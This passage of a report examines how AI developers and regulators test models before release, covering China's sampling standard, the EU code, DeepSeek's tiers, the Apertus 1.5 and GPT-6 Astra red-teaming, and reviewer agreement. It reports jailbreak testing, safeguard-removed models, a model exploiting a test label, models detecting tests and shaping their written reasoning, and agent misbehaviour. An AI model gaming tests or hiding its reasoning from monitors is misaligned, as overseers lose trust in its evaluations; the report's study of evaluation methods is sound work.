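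Some documents show how a finding affected what the developer released. Meta reported that Muse Spark without safeguards reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. After adding safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model. Meta itself set the threshold and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### Late and missing documents

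Some models launch with no accompanying document, as Grok 4 did in July 2025. It is hard to say how common this is. The institute's comparison of testing shows what companies had published by June 2026, but not how long after each launch they published it. The institute found no published tests for dangerous capabilities for four of the nine flagship models, which is the closest the comparison comes to a count of missing documents.

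Casper and colleagues could find only one technical report for any of the FLUX image generators, and it appeared after a study had identified FLUX models as common tools for making deepfakes. The report contained only one to three sentences on choosing training data for safety and did not mention the other four safeguards.

A document may also appear on time but leave the details to an older one. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for more information about the tests. This avoids repetition if the method stayed the same, but readers have to work out which details apply to the new model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published its own paper in August 2025, the month of the release, while METR's account is dated 23 October, more than two months after people began downloading the weights.

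### How far to trust silence and statements

Developers may leave a check unreported partly because they have no shared list of tests to publish. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced open-weight models. Chinese rules require companies to assess the security of some AI services before deployment, but the results may go to a regulator rather than the public. These national rules also don't specifically cover risks such as help with biological weapons, so a completed assessment would not fill every gap in the table.

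Secrecy can also be justified, because details of a successful test on biological weapons might help someone build such a weapon. OpenAI told the institute that some outside evaluators, including government evaluators in the US and the UK, prefer not to publish their full findings.

Companies that answer surveys may look more careful than those that don't. OpenAI and Google gave details of testers' access in the institute's survey, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it. Findings also depend on where researchers look, as Alibaba's case shows. The institute found no tests for scheming or misalignment in the documents for Qwen 3.5 Max, yet its reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies.

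If every reported test took place, the number of reported tests is a minimum for the number run. The developer of one of the ten popular open-weight models reported tampering tests. If half of the developers that run such tests report them, the best guess is that two of the ten models were tested. If only one in five does, the best guess is five. The documents can't show which reporting rate is right. The lack of a report is still some evidence that no test was run, because developers have a strong reason to publish reassuring results, though not embarrassing ones.

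The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations. Z.ai published no details of those evaluations, so readers can't tell what the company tested or what it found.

Even an accurate report may describe a model slightly different from the one released. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, though it described the changes. When outsiders test a model, the developer often controls what the public reads about the findings. Google and OpenAI each have the final say over what goes into their model or system cards. Google also writes its own summary of its testers' findings, and OpenAI's testers need approval before they publish findings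 from the pre-release period.

Disclosures are most credible when someone outside the company can contradict them. METR's separate account of gpt-oss is stronger evidence than OpenAI's account alone, even though OpenAI chose what to share with METR. A company's list of the recommendations it rejected also deserves some weight, because a company that only wanted to look careful would probably not have published it.

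## Laws, standards and company policies that require a check

A developer that publishes nothing about its checks may still have run some because a law, a regulator or its own policy required them. These requirements address different risks. Chinese regulators mostly want to know whether a chatbot's answers contain prohibited or harmful content. The European Union's rules for the most capable models and DeepSeek's own policy cover rarer, more severe dangers, such as large cyberattacks.

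### China's test for public AI services

Companies in China have to file some generative AI services with the authorities, especially those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in February 2024 by the national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), sets out how companies should assess the safety of such a service and requires them to submit a report of the assessment with their filing.

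The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a more detailed version as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, so some companies helped write the test for their own services.

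The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. None is specifically about hacking or weapons. In 2024 TC260 told companies to watch for models that could write malware or create biological weapons, but it put this in the general provisions, not among the 31 risks used for scoring.

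To prepare for the test, a company assembles banks of questions and must update them at least once a month. The main bank covers all 31 risks and every language the service supports. Graders judge the model's answers to a random sample of the questions.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content, human check | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | People |
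| Acceptable content, automated check | The same bank | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | Keyword lists and classifier programs |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused | People |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused | People |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and the service must pass all four tests. The last test detects models that avoid risky answers by refusing too often. Its questions cover topics such as China's political system, history and customs, as well as gender, age and health.

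The main text requires only the 90% pass mark. The sample sizes and the limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods, so a company has some freedom to test differently.

The Chinese standard is unusually specific about human review. A company that follows its method has people read at least 1,000 outputs, while none of the nine flagship models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison came with a figure for how many outputs people had read. But the method doesn't specify how many people must judge each answer, what they need to know, or whether they may work for the company that wants to launch the service.

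Graders score the model's output before any filter alters it, so the result is more relevant to someone who downloads the model than a test of the finished chatbot would be. But it doesn't show how the model behaves after someone removes its refusals.

### What a 90% pass mark lets through

If a service gives an unacceptable answer to 8% of the test questions, and the 1,000 sampled answers are independent, it will give 80 unacceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6. The service fails only if more than 100 answers are unacceptable, which is more than two standard deviations above the average, so it passes about 99% of the time.

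The same calculation for other failure rates gives the chance of passing the human check:

| True share of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to tell an 8% failure rate from a 12% one, so the test works fairly well as intended, but its pass mark is lenient. Most users don't ask about subversion or trade secrets, so an 8% failure rate on test questions would not mean that 8% of ordinary conversations go wrong. But a popular service that fails this often on risky questions will produce many bad answers.

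The test is much weaker against rare faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 answers, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that a sample of 1,000 will not include it. Even when graders do see it, it counts as just one of the 100 failures the service is allowed. The scoring gives every failure the same weight, whether the answer endangers someone's life or infringes a copyright.

A service can also fail repeatedly in one area with little effect on its overall result. The question bank needs only 20 questions on some risks, including invasion of privacy. If a service answered all 20 unacceptably, a sample of half the bank would include about ten of them, a tenth of the permitted failures. A separate pass mark for each risk would reveal this, though it would need many more questions per risk to be reliable.

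A company that assesses itself also writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers, so it can make the test easier without breaking any numerical limit. The method also does not limit the number of attempts. A service with an 11% failure rate would have more than a 50% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, each with a new, independent sample.

The test before launch can still lead to improvements. Companies must also deal promptly with safety problems they find while the service is running, and set up a process for reassessing the model after important updates. They should have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. These duties may matter more than the test for catching rare faults, because a running service produces far more than 1,000 answers.

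Little is publicly known about how well companies comply. They submit their assessment reports to the authorities, so outsiders can't tell how many services failed at first or what companies changed afterwards. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

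### Publishing weights without a service

Publishing a model's weights probably does not trigger the Chinese assessment by itself. The standard applies to companies and individuals who provide content generation to the public "in the form of interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.," and weights generate no content until someone runs them. Regulators could interpret the "etc." more broadly, but on the ordinary reading, whoever builds a public service with the downloaded model is the provider and has to assess it.

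Many open-weight models come from companies that also run a service. DeepSeek offers its models through a website and an API, so it has to meet the rules for public services whether or not it releases the weights. A developer with no service of its own still has a commercial reason to file. Under the 2024 requirements, a company that builds a service on someone else's foundation model has to use one that has been through filing, so a developer that doesn't file will lose Chinese business customers.

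The standard also covers services that run on a user's phone or computer. The provider must activate the service through official channels, install a module that screens the model's output, and send security patches when the device is online. A model can therefore run locally and still have guardrails, as long as a company supplies and maintains the software around it.

### Voluntary evaluation in the United States and the EU code

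A US executive order of June 2026 provides for evaluating models before release but lets developers decide whether to take part. A voluntary scheme can still find faults in the models that developers submit, and a company may join to reassure its customers. But it does little about developers that don't want to know about their models' faults or don't want the government to know.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models and adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Providers can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, to show that they comply. Signing the code is optional and is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

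For a model with systemic risk, a signatory commits to identifying the risks, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm could be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead. Before placing the model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report on the model, its risks and the safeguards. The report gives the regulator information that a published system card may leave out.

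The code sets no common pass mark like China's 90%. Each signatory writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. This makes sense for dangers that nobody can measure with a single score, but two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both following the code.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test models with systemic risk, alongside the company's own tests. A company can do without them if the model is as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

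Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the code's documentation measures, unless the model has systemic risk. An open-weight model with systemic risk needs the same risk assessment and report as a hosted one.

Signatories have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or delete them. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. This resembles the test of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

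A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of the modified version, and its commitments under the code's transparency chapter then cover only the modification. This is more sensible than holding the original developer responsible for every later change, but it will not work against someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the copy anonymously.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether signatories keep these commitments. The full report goes to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only "as necessary". They also commit to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents, but an open-weight developer can monitor its own service and not the downloaded copies.

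### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control, 刘 explains, means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

According to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators ask in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to would therefore look safer than one that deceives them unprompted. The lack of that tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to behave differently.

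The policy separates approval for DeepSeek's website and API from approval for publishing weights. To decide whether to publish the weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading hosted models, and assigns it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
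| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | An analysis of how close the model comes to a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented margin of safety, and approval by the committee |

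DeepSeek assigns a tier for each risk area rather than for the model as a whole, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. A model with mediocre overall benchmark scores could still be the best available at persuading people of falsehoods. Separate tiers would put that model in L3 for manipulation, while an average would hide the risk.

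The tests without guardrails cover all four areas and apply to every model DeepSeek plans to publish, whatever its tier. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will hold back the release. It can then use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 魏's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The policy specifies what the company will do after a bad finding, which many of the documents developers publish do not.

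The tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If a rival then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Publishing it now adds less risk, but the "boiling frog" problem remains, because many small additions can still add up to a large risk. According to 程, DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. This would make the problem visible, but it would not stop a release unless somebody acted on the record.

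DeepSeek keeps a great deal of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore learn that an L3 model had a sufficient margin, but not how large it was or how DeepSeek measured it.

The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, but it does not have to. DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This separation is a useful protection for the evaluators, but it is weaker at the final approval because the committee includes product and operations staff, who may understand the model well and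 still have a strong interest in launching it.

DeepSeek has promised that future model cards will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy. They will name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. Readers will then be able to check at least whether DeepSeek reports these steps. DeepSeek has already commissioned an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro for a fee that did not depend on the results.

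The policy is too new to have a compliance record. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce commitments they wrote for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek badly wants to publish an L3 model whose safety margin is debatable.

### Tiers compared with risk zones

In November 2026, shortly before DeepSeek published its policy, Tse and colleagues proposed three zones for open-weight releases in their framework:

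- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that somebody has altered to remove the refusals. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards. The developer restricts access, releases the model in stages, or hosts it while it considers whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

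DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with its rivals, while the zones depend on how much harm it could do. If the strongest open-weight model were already dangerous, a slightly weaker one would be in L1 but could still be in the yellow or red zone. A model that beats every rival would be in L3, but it could be in the green zone if its whole generation were fairly harmless. DeepSeek's red-line analysis does consider absolute harm, but the policy requires it only for models in L2 or above.

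Tse and colleagues use comparisons with rivals to decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation, with a third-party audit, for an open-weight model that exceeds the best hosted models, and lighter checks for models well below them. This seems better than using the comparison to decide whether to release a model, because a model's rank is a reasonable guide to how much is unknown about it.

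A developer places a model in a zone by considering four things: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. As in Thinking Machines' proposal, a model's zone can change as society's defences improve. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones.

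The framework is stricter than DeepSeek's policy about what to test. DeepSeek requires tests without guardrails, but removing guardrails alone leaves the model's refusal training in place. Tse and colleagues also call for tests after harmful fine-tuning. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model's training, tools or release method. A developer that had tested a model only for its own API would have to test it again before publishing the weights.

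DeepSeek's evaluators test for loss of control before publishing any weights. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, do not count it among the risks they think open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence for this, though they would add it if such evidence appeared.

No authority enforces the framework, and developers can adopt as much of it as they like. Z.ai helped write the framework, which uses the company's earlier staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Because that release came before the framework, it doesn't show that any developer has complied with it.

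## How human reviewers check outputs, and how reliable they are

Laws and company policies may require a review without showing what the reviewers do. One of the fullest public accounts of a human review concerns Apertus 1.5, a pair of open-weight models that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in October 2026. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading models.

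### The review of Apertus 1.5

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step review. The team first ran each release candidate through automated safety benchmarks. People then tested it by hand, while outside organisations examined it separately. Finally, the safety and security lead wrote a recommendation, which informed the release decision along with the full review report. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release, even if the model scored well on average.

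The reviewers tested every case in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has a different alphabet, many speakers in Switzerland and comparatively little text for training models.

For risks from malicious users, they tested two versions of each candidate model, the ordinary one and one with its safeguards removed. With the ordinary version, a reviewer played a user who hid a harmful aim behind innocent curiosity, over several turns and several separate conversations.

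Three outside bodies had early access, including to the versions with safeguards removed. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested hacking ability. Spiez Laboratory, part of the federal civil protection office, tested knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk.

| Risk area | What reviewers looked for | What they reported |
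|---|---|---|
| Chemical, radiological and explosive weapons | Instructions that a moderately skilled attacker could follow at home | Safeguard-removed versions wrote realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient by itself or went beyond what is on the web |
| Military and insurgent knowledge | Help with preparing attacks | Nothing useful, even with refusals removed |
| Information operations | Fake biographies, posts and short articles in smaller languages | No texts that escaped free online detectors of AI writing |
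| Sexual abuse, especially of children | Help with crimes modelled on Swiss Supreme Court cases | Clearly better than Apertus 1.0, and in line with similar open-weight models |
| Hacking | Help with designing, supporting or hiding attacks | Limited help, and less than from other common open-weight models |
| Instructions hidden in images | Obedience to text in a picture, including white text on white | None |
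| Political disinformation | Repetition of known false stories, and bias about disputed territories | Very little |
| Health advice | Questions that assume a harmful claim is true | Consistent warnings, except in Serbian |
| Defamation | False statements about private people, including an invented lawsuit | Mostly refusals, but the model didn't reliably reject the invented lawsuit in Serbian |

The Serbian results are the most informative. The models also refused weapons requests less often in Serbian, although the team judged that this didn't matter because the recipes were useless. Apertus 1.0, on which the new models build, was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. If Serbian, the only low-resource language in the review, had faults that the other four languages did not, the models probably have the same faults in many of the untested languages.

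None of these findings blocked the release. For health advice and defamation, Xu and colleagues explain that the models were still an improvement on other commonly used open-weight models. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable if Serbian speakers would otherwise use a worse model. But the developer still released a model in which reviewers had found a fault that could hurt people.

Some of the tests were narrow. The weapons review assumed an attacker working at home, so it left out nuclear weapons and the making of biological weapons, which needs special equipment. The team considers those tests more important for frontier models than for one of this size. The test of information operations seems weaker, because people who read a post on social media rarely run it through a detector.

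The team also lists gaps in its testing. It did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice, and it ran out of time to finish adding a benchmark on how people relate to the model. It ran manual tests on suicide and self-harm but did not report the results, because it could not be sure the tests measured what they were meant to.

Xu and colleagues withhold the exact criteria for the manual review because these could help people with malicious aims, and they provide the full review report only on request. In their published description, they don't say how many people took part, how many outputs they reviewed, how many hours they spent or who made the final decision. They summarise Orange Cyberdefense's conclusions about hacking but not Spiez Laboratory's about weapons. The team did publish the ratings from its human evaluation of translations, which are not dangerous.

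### Testing by hand and by future users

Besides the safety review, team members tried the models informally during development and repeatedly found faults that the benchmarks had missed. The 1.5 models sometimes produced outputs that named another company as their developer, particularly in less common languages. The team could not identify the cause, and the released models still have this fault.

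Users had found a different fault in Apertus 1.0, whose answers broke down in long conversations, especially when people switched languages. In response, the team added an automatic measure of repetitive text to its tests for the next model.

About a month before the release, roughly 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested whether the models were ready for use in real products. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, investigated a failure in the 70B model. The model was supposed to request information from another program and wait for the reply, but a faulty setting let it continue and invent the reply. The team corrected the setting, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix in the release candidate.

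This is the clearest case in the Apertus account of an outside finding changing the release. It was an engineering fault with a known cause, so it was much easier to fix than bad health advice in one language.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fairly detailed account of red-teaming a hosted model. Four private organisations with experience of OpenAI's models combined human expertise with automated methods to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI gave them a special API that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could. It also asked them to submit their attack transcripts so it could reproduce and fix what they found.

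OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it made the model do things that company policy forbids and the model remained capable while doing them. For hacking, OpenAI tried a candidate jailbreak first on part of ExploitBench and then on all of it. ExploitBench is a benchmark in which models try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks.

The four organisations found no jailbreaks that met these criteria. This is good evidence that powerful jailbreaks were hard to find, but a jailbreak that worked for only a few requests might not have qualified. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them before launch.

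People outside a company may also disagree with it about whether a jailbreak exists. Anthropic reported that internal and external testers had red-teamed the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a hosted model. According to SecurityWeek, the company soon disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model with a prompt.

A separate non-profit, SecureBio, tested Astra's knowledge of biology and its safeguards, partly by hand. In one test, a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals produced a plan for evading the screening of DNA orders. The plan received full marks on both criteria, which SecureBio had not seen before. SecureBio's experts then read the plan and raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability. Their concerns left SecureBio uncertain whether the plan would work in practice, making the result less alarming than it would have looked from the score alone.

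As with Apertus, the findings went into an internal report that informed the release decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

In its account of the jailbreak testing, OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or how many hours they worked, but it says one part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The security company Penligent reports that four private organisations tested the earlier GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. That was longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI had previously given as the longest continuous access for any outside tester. But a month of access could mean one person working occasionally or a large team working full time.

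### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often measure how reliable reviewers' judgements are by giving two people the same outputs and calculating the percentage on which they agree. This percentage can mislead when most outputs are harmless, because two careless reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If p is the share of outputs on which they agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

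Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 outputs and mark ten as harmful, with only five in common. They agree on 190 outputs, or 95%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Kappa describes their agreement better than the 95% does, since each reviewer missed half of what the other flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle many reviewers and graded scales. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of models' answers on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.80 overall, which is good, but it ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's answers to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Reviewers who agree about one model may agree much less about another. Part of the difference may be statistical, because alpha can be low when nearly all of a model's answers receive the same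 rating.

The disagreements were mostly small. The most common was whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, likewise found that reviewers most often disagreed about whether an answer was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". They almost never rated the same answer at opposite ends of the scale.

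People are fairly reliable at recognising very harmful answers, but their disagreements over mild ones can decide whether a model passes. Under the Chinese sampling rule, for example, a service fails if more than 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable. If 60 answers are clearly unacceptable and another 80 are borderline, a reviewer who accepts all the borderline answers will pass the service, while one who rejects them all will count 140 failures and fail it.

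### Experts disagree too

Much red-teaming relies on people without specialist training. Anthropic's 2022 dataset of almost 39,000 attacks on its models, for example, came from paid crowdworkers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that such workers often start with less expertise but can gain it over time. Without that expertise, they can recognise an insult, but probably not a wrong drug dose or a missing step in a laboratory procedure.

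Even expert reviewers may apply different standards. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two mental health specialists independently judge whether a chatbot's counselling replies were harmful, and compared each specialist with an automated grader. The published rates imply that one specialist judged 82 of 91 replies harmful (90%) and the other 67 of 90 (74%). These totals exclude replies each specialist rated neutral, but there were too few of those to explain the gap.

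The automated grader agreed with the stricter specialist on 87% of replies and with the other on 80%. *MHSafeEval* calls this strong alignment, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 and 0.39. A grader that labelled every reply harmful would have agreed with the stricter specialist on 90% of replies. The sample contained too few harmless replies to show whether the grader could recognise them.

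### People and automated graders

Automated graders can score far more outputs than people can read, but they seem to work best on clear cases in widely used languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared human and GPT-4o judgements on a 5% sample of answers in South Asian languages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation, but 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. It varied less by language, from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.65 in Marathi.

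Automated graders also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested three of them on answers from models that look up documents before replying. Two specialised graders, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, had a kappa of 0.66, while the other two pairs had 0.47 and 0.48. A developer could therefore change a model's measured failure rate by changing the grader. But the graders generally showed the same trends when their results were averaged over many answers. This makes an automated grader more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whether a single answer is safe.

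Automated graders are often more consistent than people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of online comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. On nine of the ten, the AI raters agreed with one another more than the people did. On whether a comment was hate speech, agreement (measured by alpha) was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the people. The two groups' overall scores were closely correlated (0.92 across 5,990 comments).

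Models that agree with one another are not necessarily accurate. They may agree because they learned from similar text and share the same blind spots. Hate speech was among the questions where the models agreed most with one another, but it was also where they agreed least with the typical human rating. People who disagree may have real differences of opinion about what is offensive, which an average from several similar models would hide. The study also used comments rather than the long answers chatbots write.

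Developers make better use of people by having them check the grader. Specialists can judge a sample of both the answers the grader passed and those it flagged. If they read only the flagged answers, they can find false alarms but not what the grader missed.

People can also notice that a test is faulty. In one OpenAI test, a model had to identify which one of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one would bind, but its analysis of the transcripts showed that some early versions of Astra had worked this out from the label "single_true" in the test's software. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason. A reviewer who looked only at the scores would not have known about the clue.

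### People and automated attackers

Grading an output and provoking a bad one are different skills. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same set of hacking challenges against AI models. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required a systematic search. People sometimes did better on those that called for creative reasoning or a new approach.

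This doesn't prove that software is the better attacker, because people who automate their attacks may also be more skilled than those who type prompts by hand. An appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains two further problems with such comparisons. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average human success rate understates what the most skilled people can do. Software may also make thousands of attempts for each human attempt, so it can have a lower success rate per attempt but still find more faults per hour.

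A fairer comparison would give manual and automated testing the same budget and count the distinct, serious faults that each finds. None of these studies reports that count, and little has been published about cost. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent, and reports growing support for combining it with automation.

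Automation can be cheap for each attempt but expensive in total. At hypothetical prices of $2 per GPU-hour and $100 per hour of specialist time, the 200,000 GPU-hours in OpenAI's partial count for Astra would cost $400,000. That would pay for 4,000 hours of specialist time, or about two years of work by one person. OpenAI's count leaves out the computing power used by the attacking models.

One of the benchmarks for Apertus 1.5 contains jailbreaks that people wrote, which software can replay against any new model. Leaving these jailbreaks out would have made the 8B model look far safer than it was, because it complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests but with 31.5% when the requests came with the jailbreaks.

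Automation can also spare people from reading disturbing material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* lists trauma among the possible harms to testers, but warns that relying too much on software can take away the independence that makes them effective. A tester who spends the day approving a program's suggestions is less likely to try ideas the program would not suggest.

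### What reading outputs can miss

Reading outputs works best when each answer is short and the harm is visible in the text. A reviewer can judge a poison recipe from a single reply. The excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o is harder to judge, because one warm reply may look harmless and the problem shows only over many conversations.

Models that work as agents are even harder to review because they can take hundreds of actions before they report back. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI monitors could find the agents' decisions that a user ought to check. In one set of experiments, the researchers changed what a program did without causing any of its existing tests to fail. For example, a program meant to count only exact matches between answers might also accept answers with a similar meaning, so its output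 would look normal but the scores would mean something different.

In another set of tests, the researchers took real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. They removed the objection and asked eight AI models to identify the decision that had caused it. No model scored above 0.52 out of 1. The best scores mostly came when they first organised the evidence for the models, linking each action to its source.

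People who checked the correct answers for these tests reached final agreement on 92% to 94% of them. This is encouraging, but they had prepared explanations and evidence to work from. Reviewing a long transcript without knowing where to look is much harder.

Reviewers who read only a sample of outputs can miss rare faults. OpenAI replayed 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and used automated grading to look for misbehaviour. It found 42 serious cases, or 0.083%, compared with 66 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the discovery formula, a person who read 1,000 of the new model's transcripts would have only a 57% chance of seeing at least one serious case. A person who read 1,000 transcripts from each model would expect to see 0.8 serious cases from the new one and 1.3 from the old one, so they could not tell which model was safer.

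Reading all 50,319 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, so software has to do most of the searching, while people read what it flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample would reveal whether the software misses common faults, but not whether it misses only the rarest ones.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the same replay of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 8.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.75% in the original work by various models, so the replay seems to have made the models more suspicious. Models may recognise red-teaming even more easily, for example when a tester asks about nerve gas in five languages.

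OpenAI tried to allow for this by removing every task in which any of the three models showed such signs. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same improvement as before the tasks were removed. This is reassuring, but the check accounts only for suspicions that the models wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told how to write its reasoning, Astra complied in 61% of cases at one typical length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers may therefore find fewer signs of suspicion in Astra's reasoning even if it recognises tests just as often.

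## Staged releases from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

Real use can reveal faults that reviewers miss. If staged releases work as their supporters argue, developers should learn something from each stage and sometimes act on it. The public record of several releases since 2019 is detailed enough to check whether this happened.

### GPT-2 in 2019

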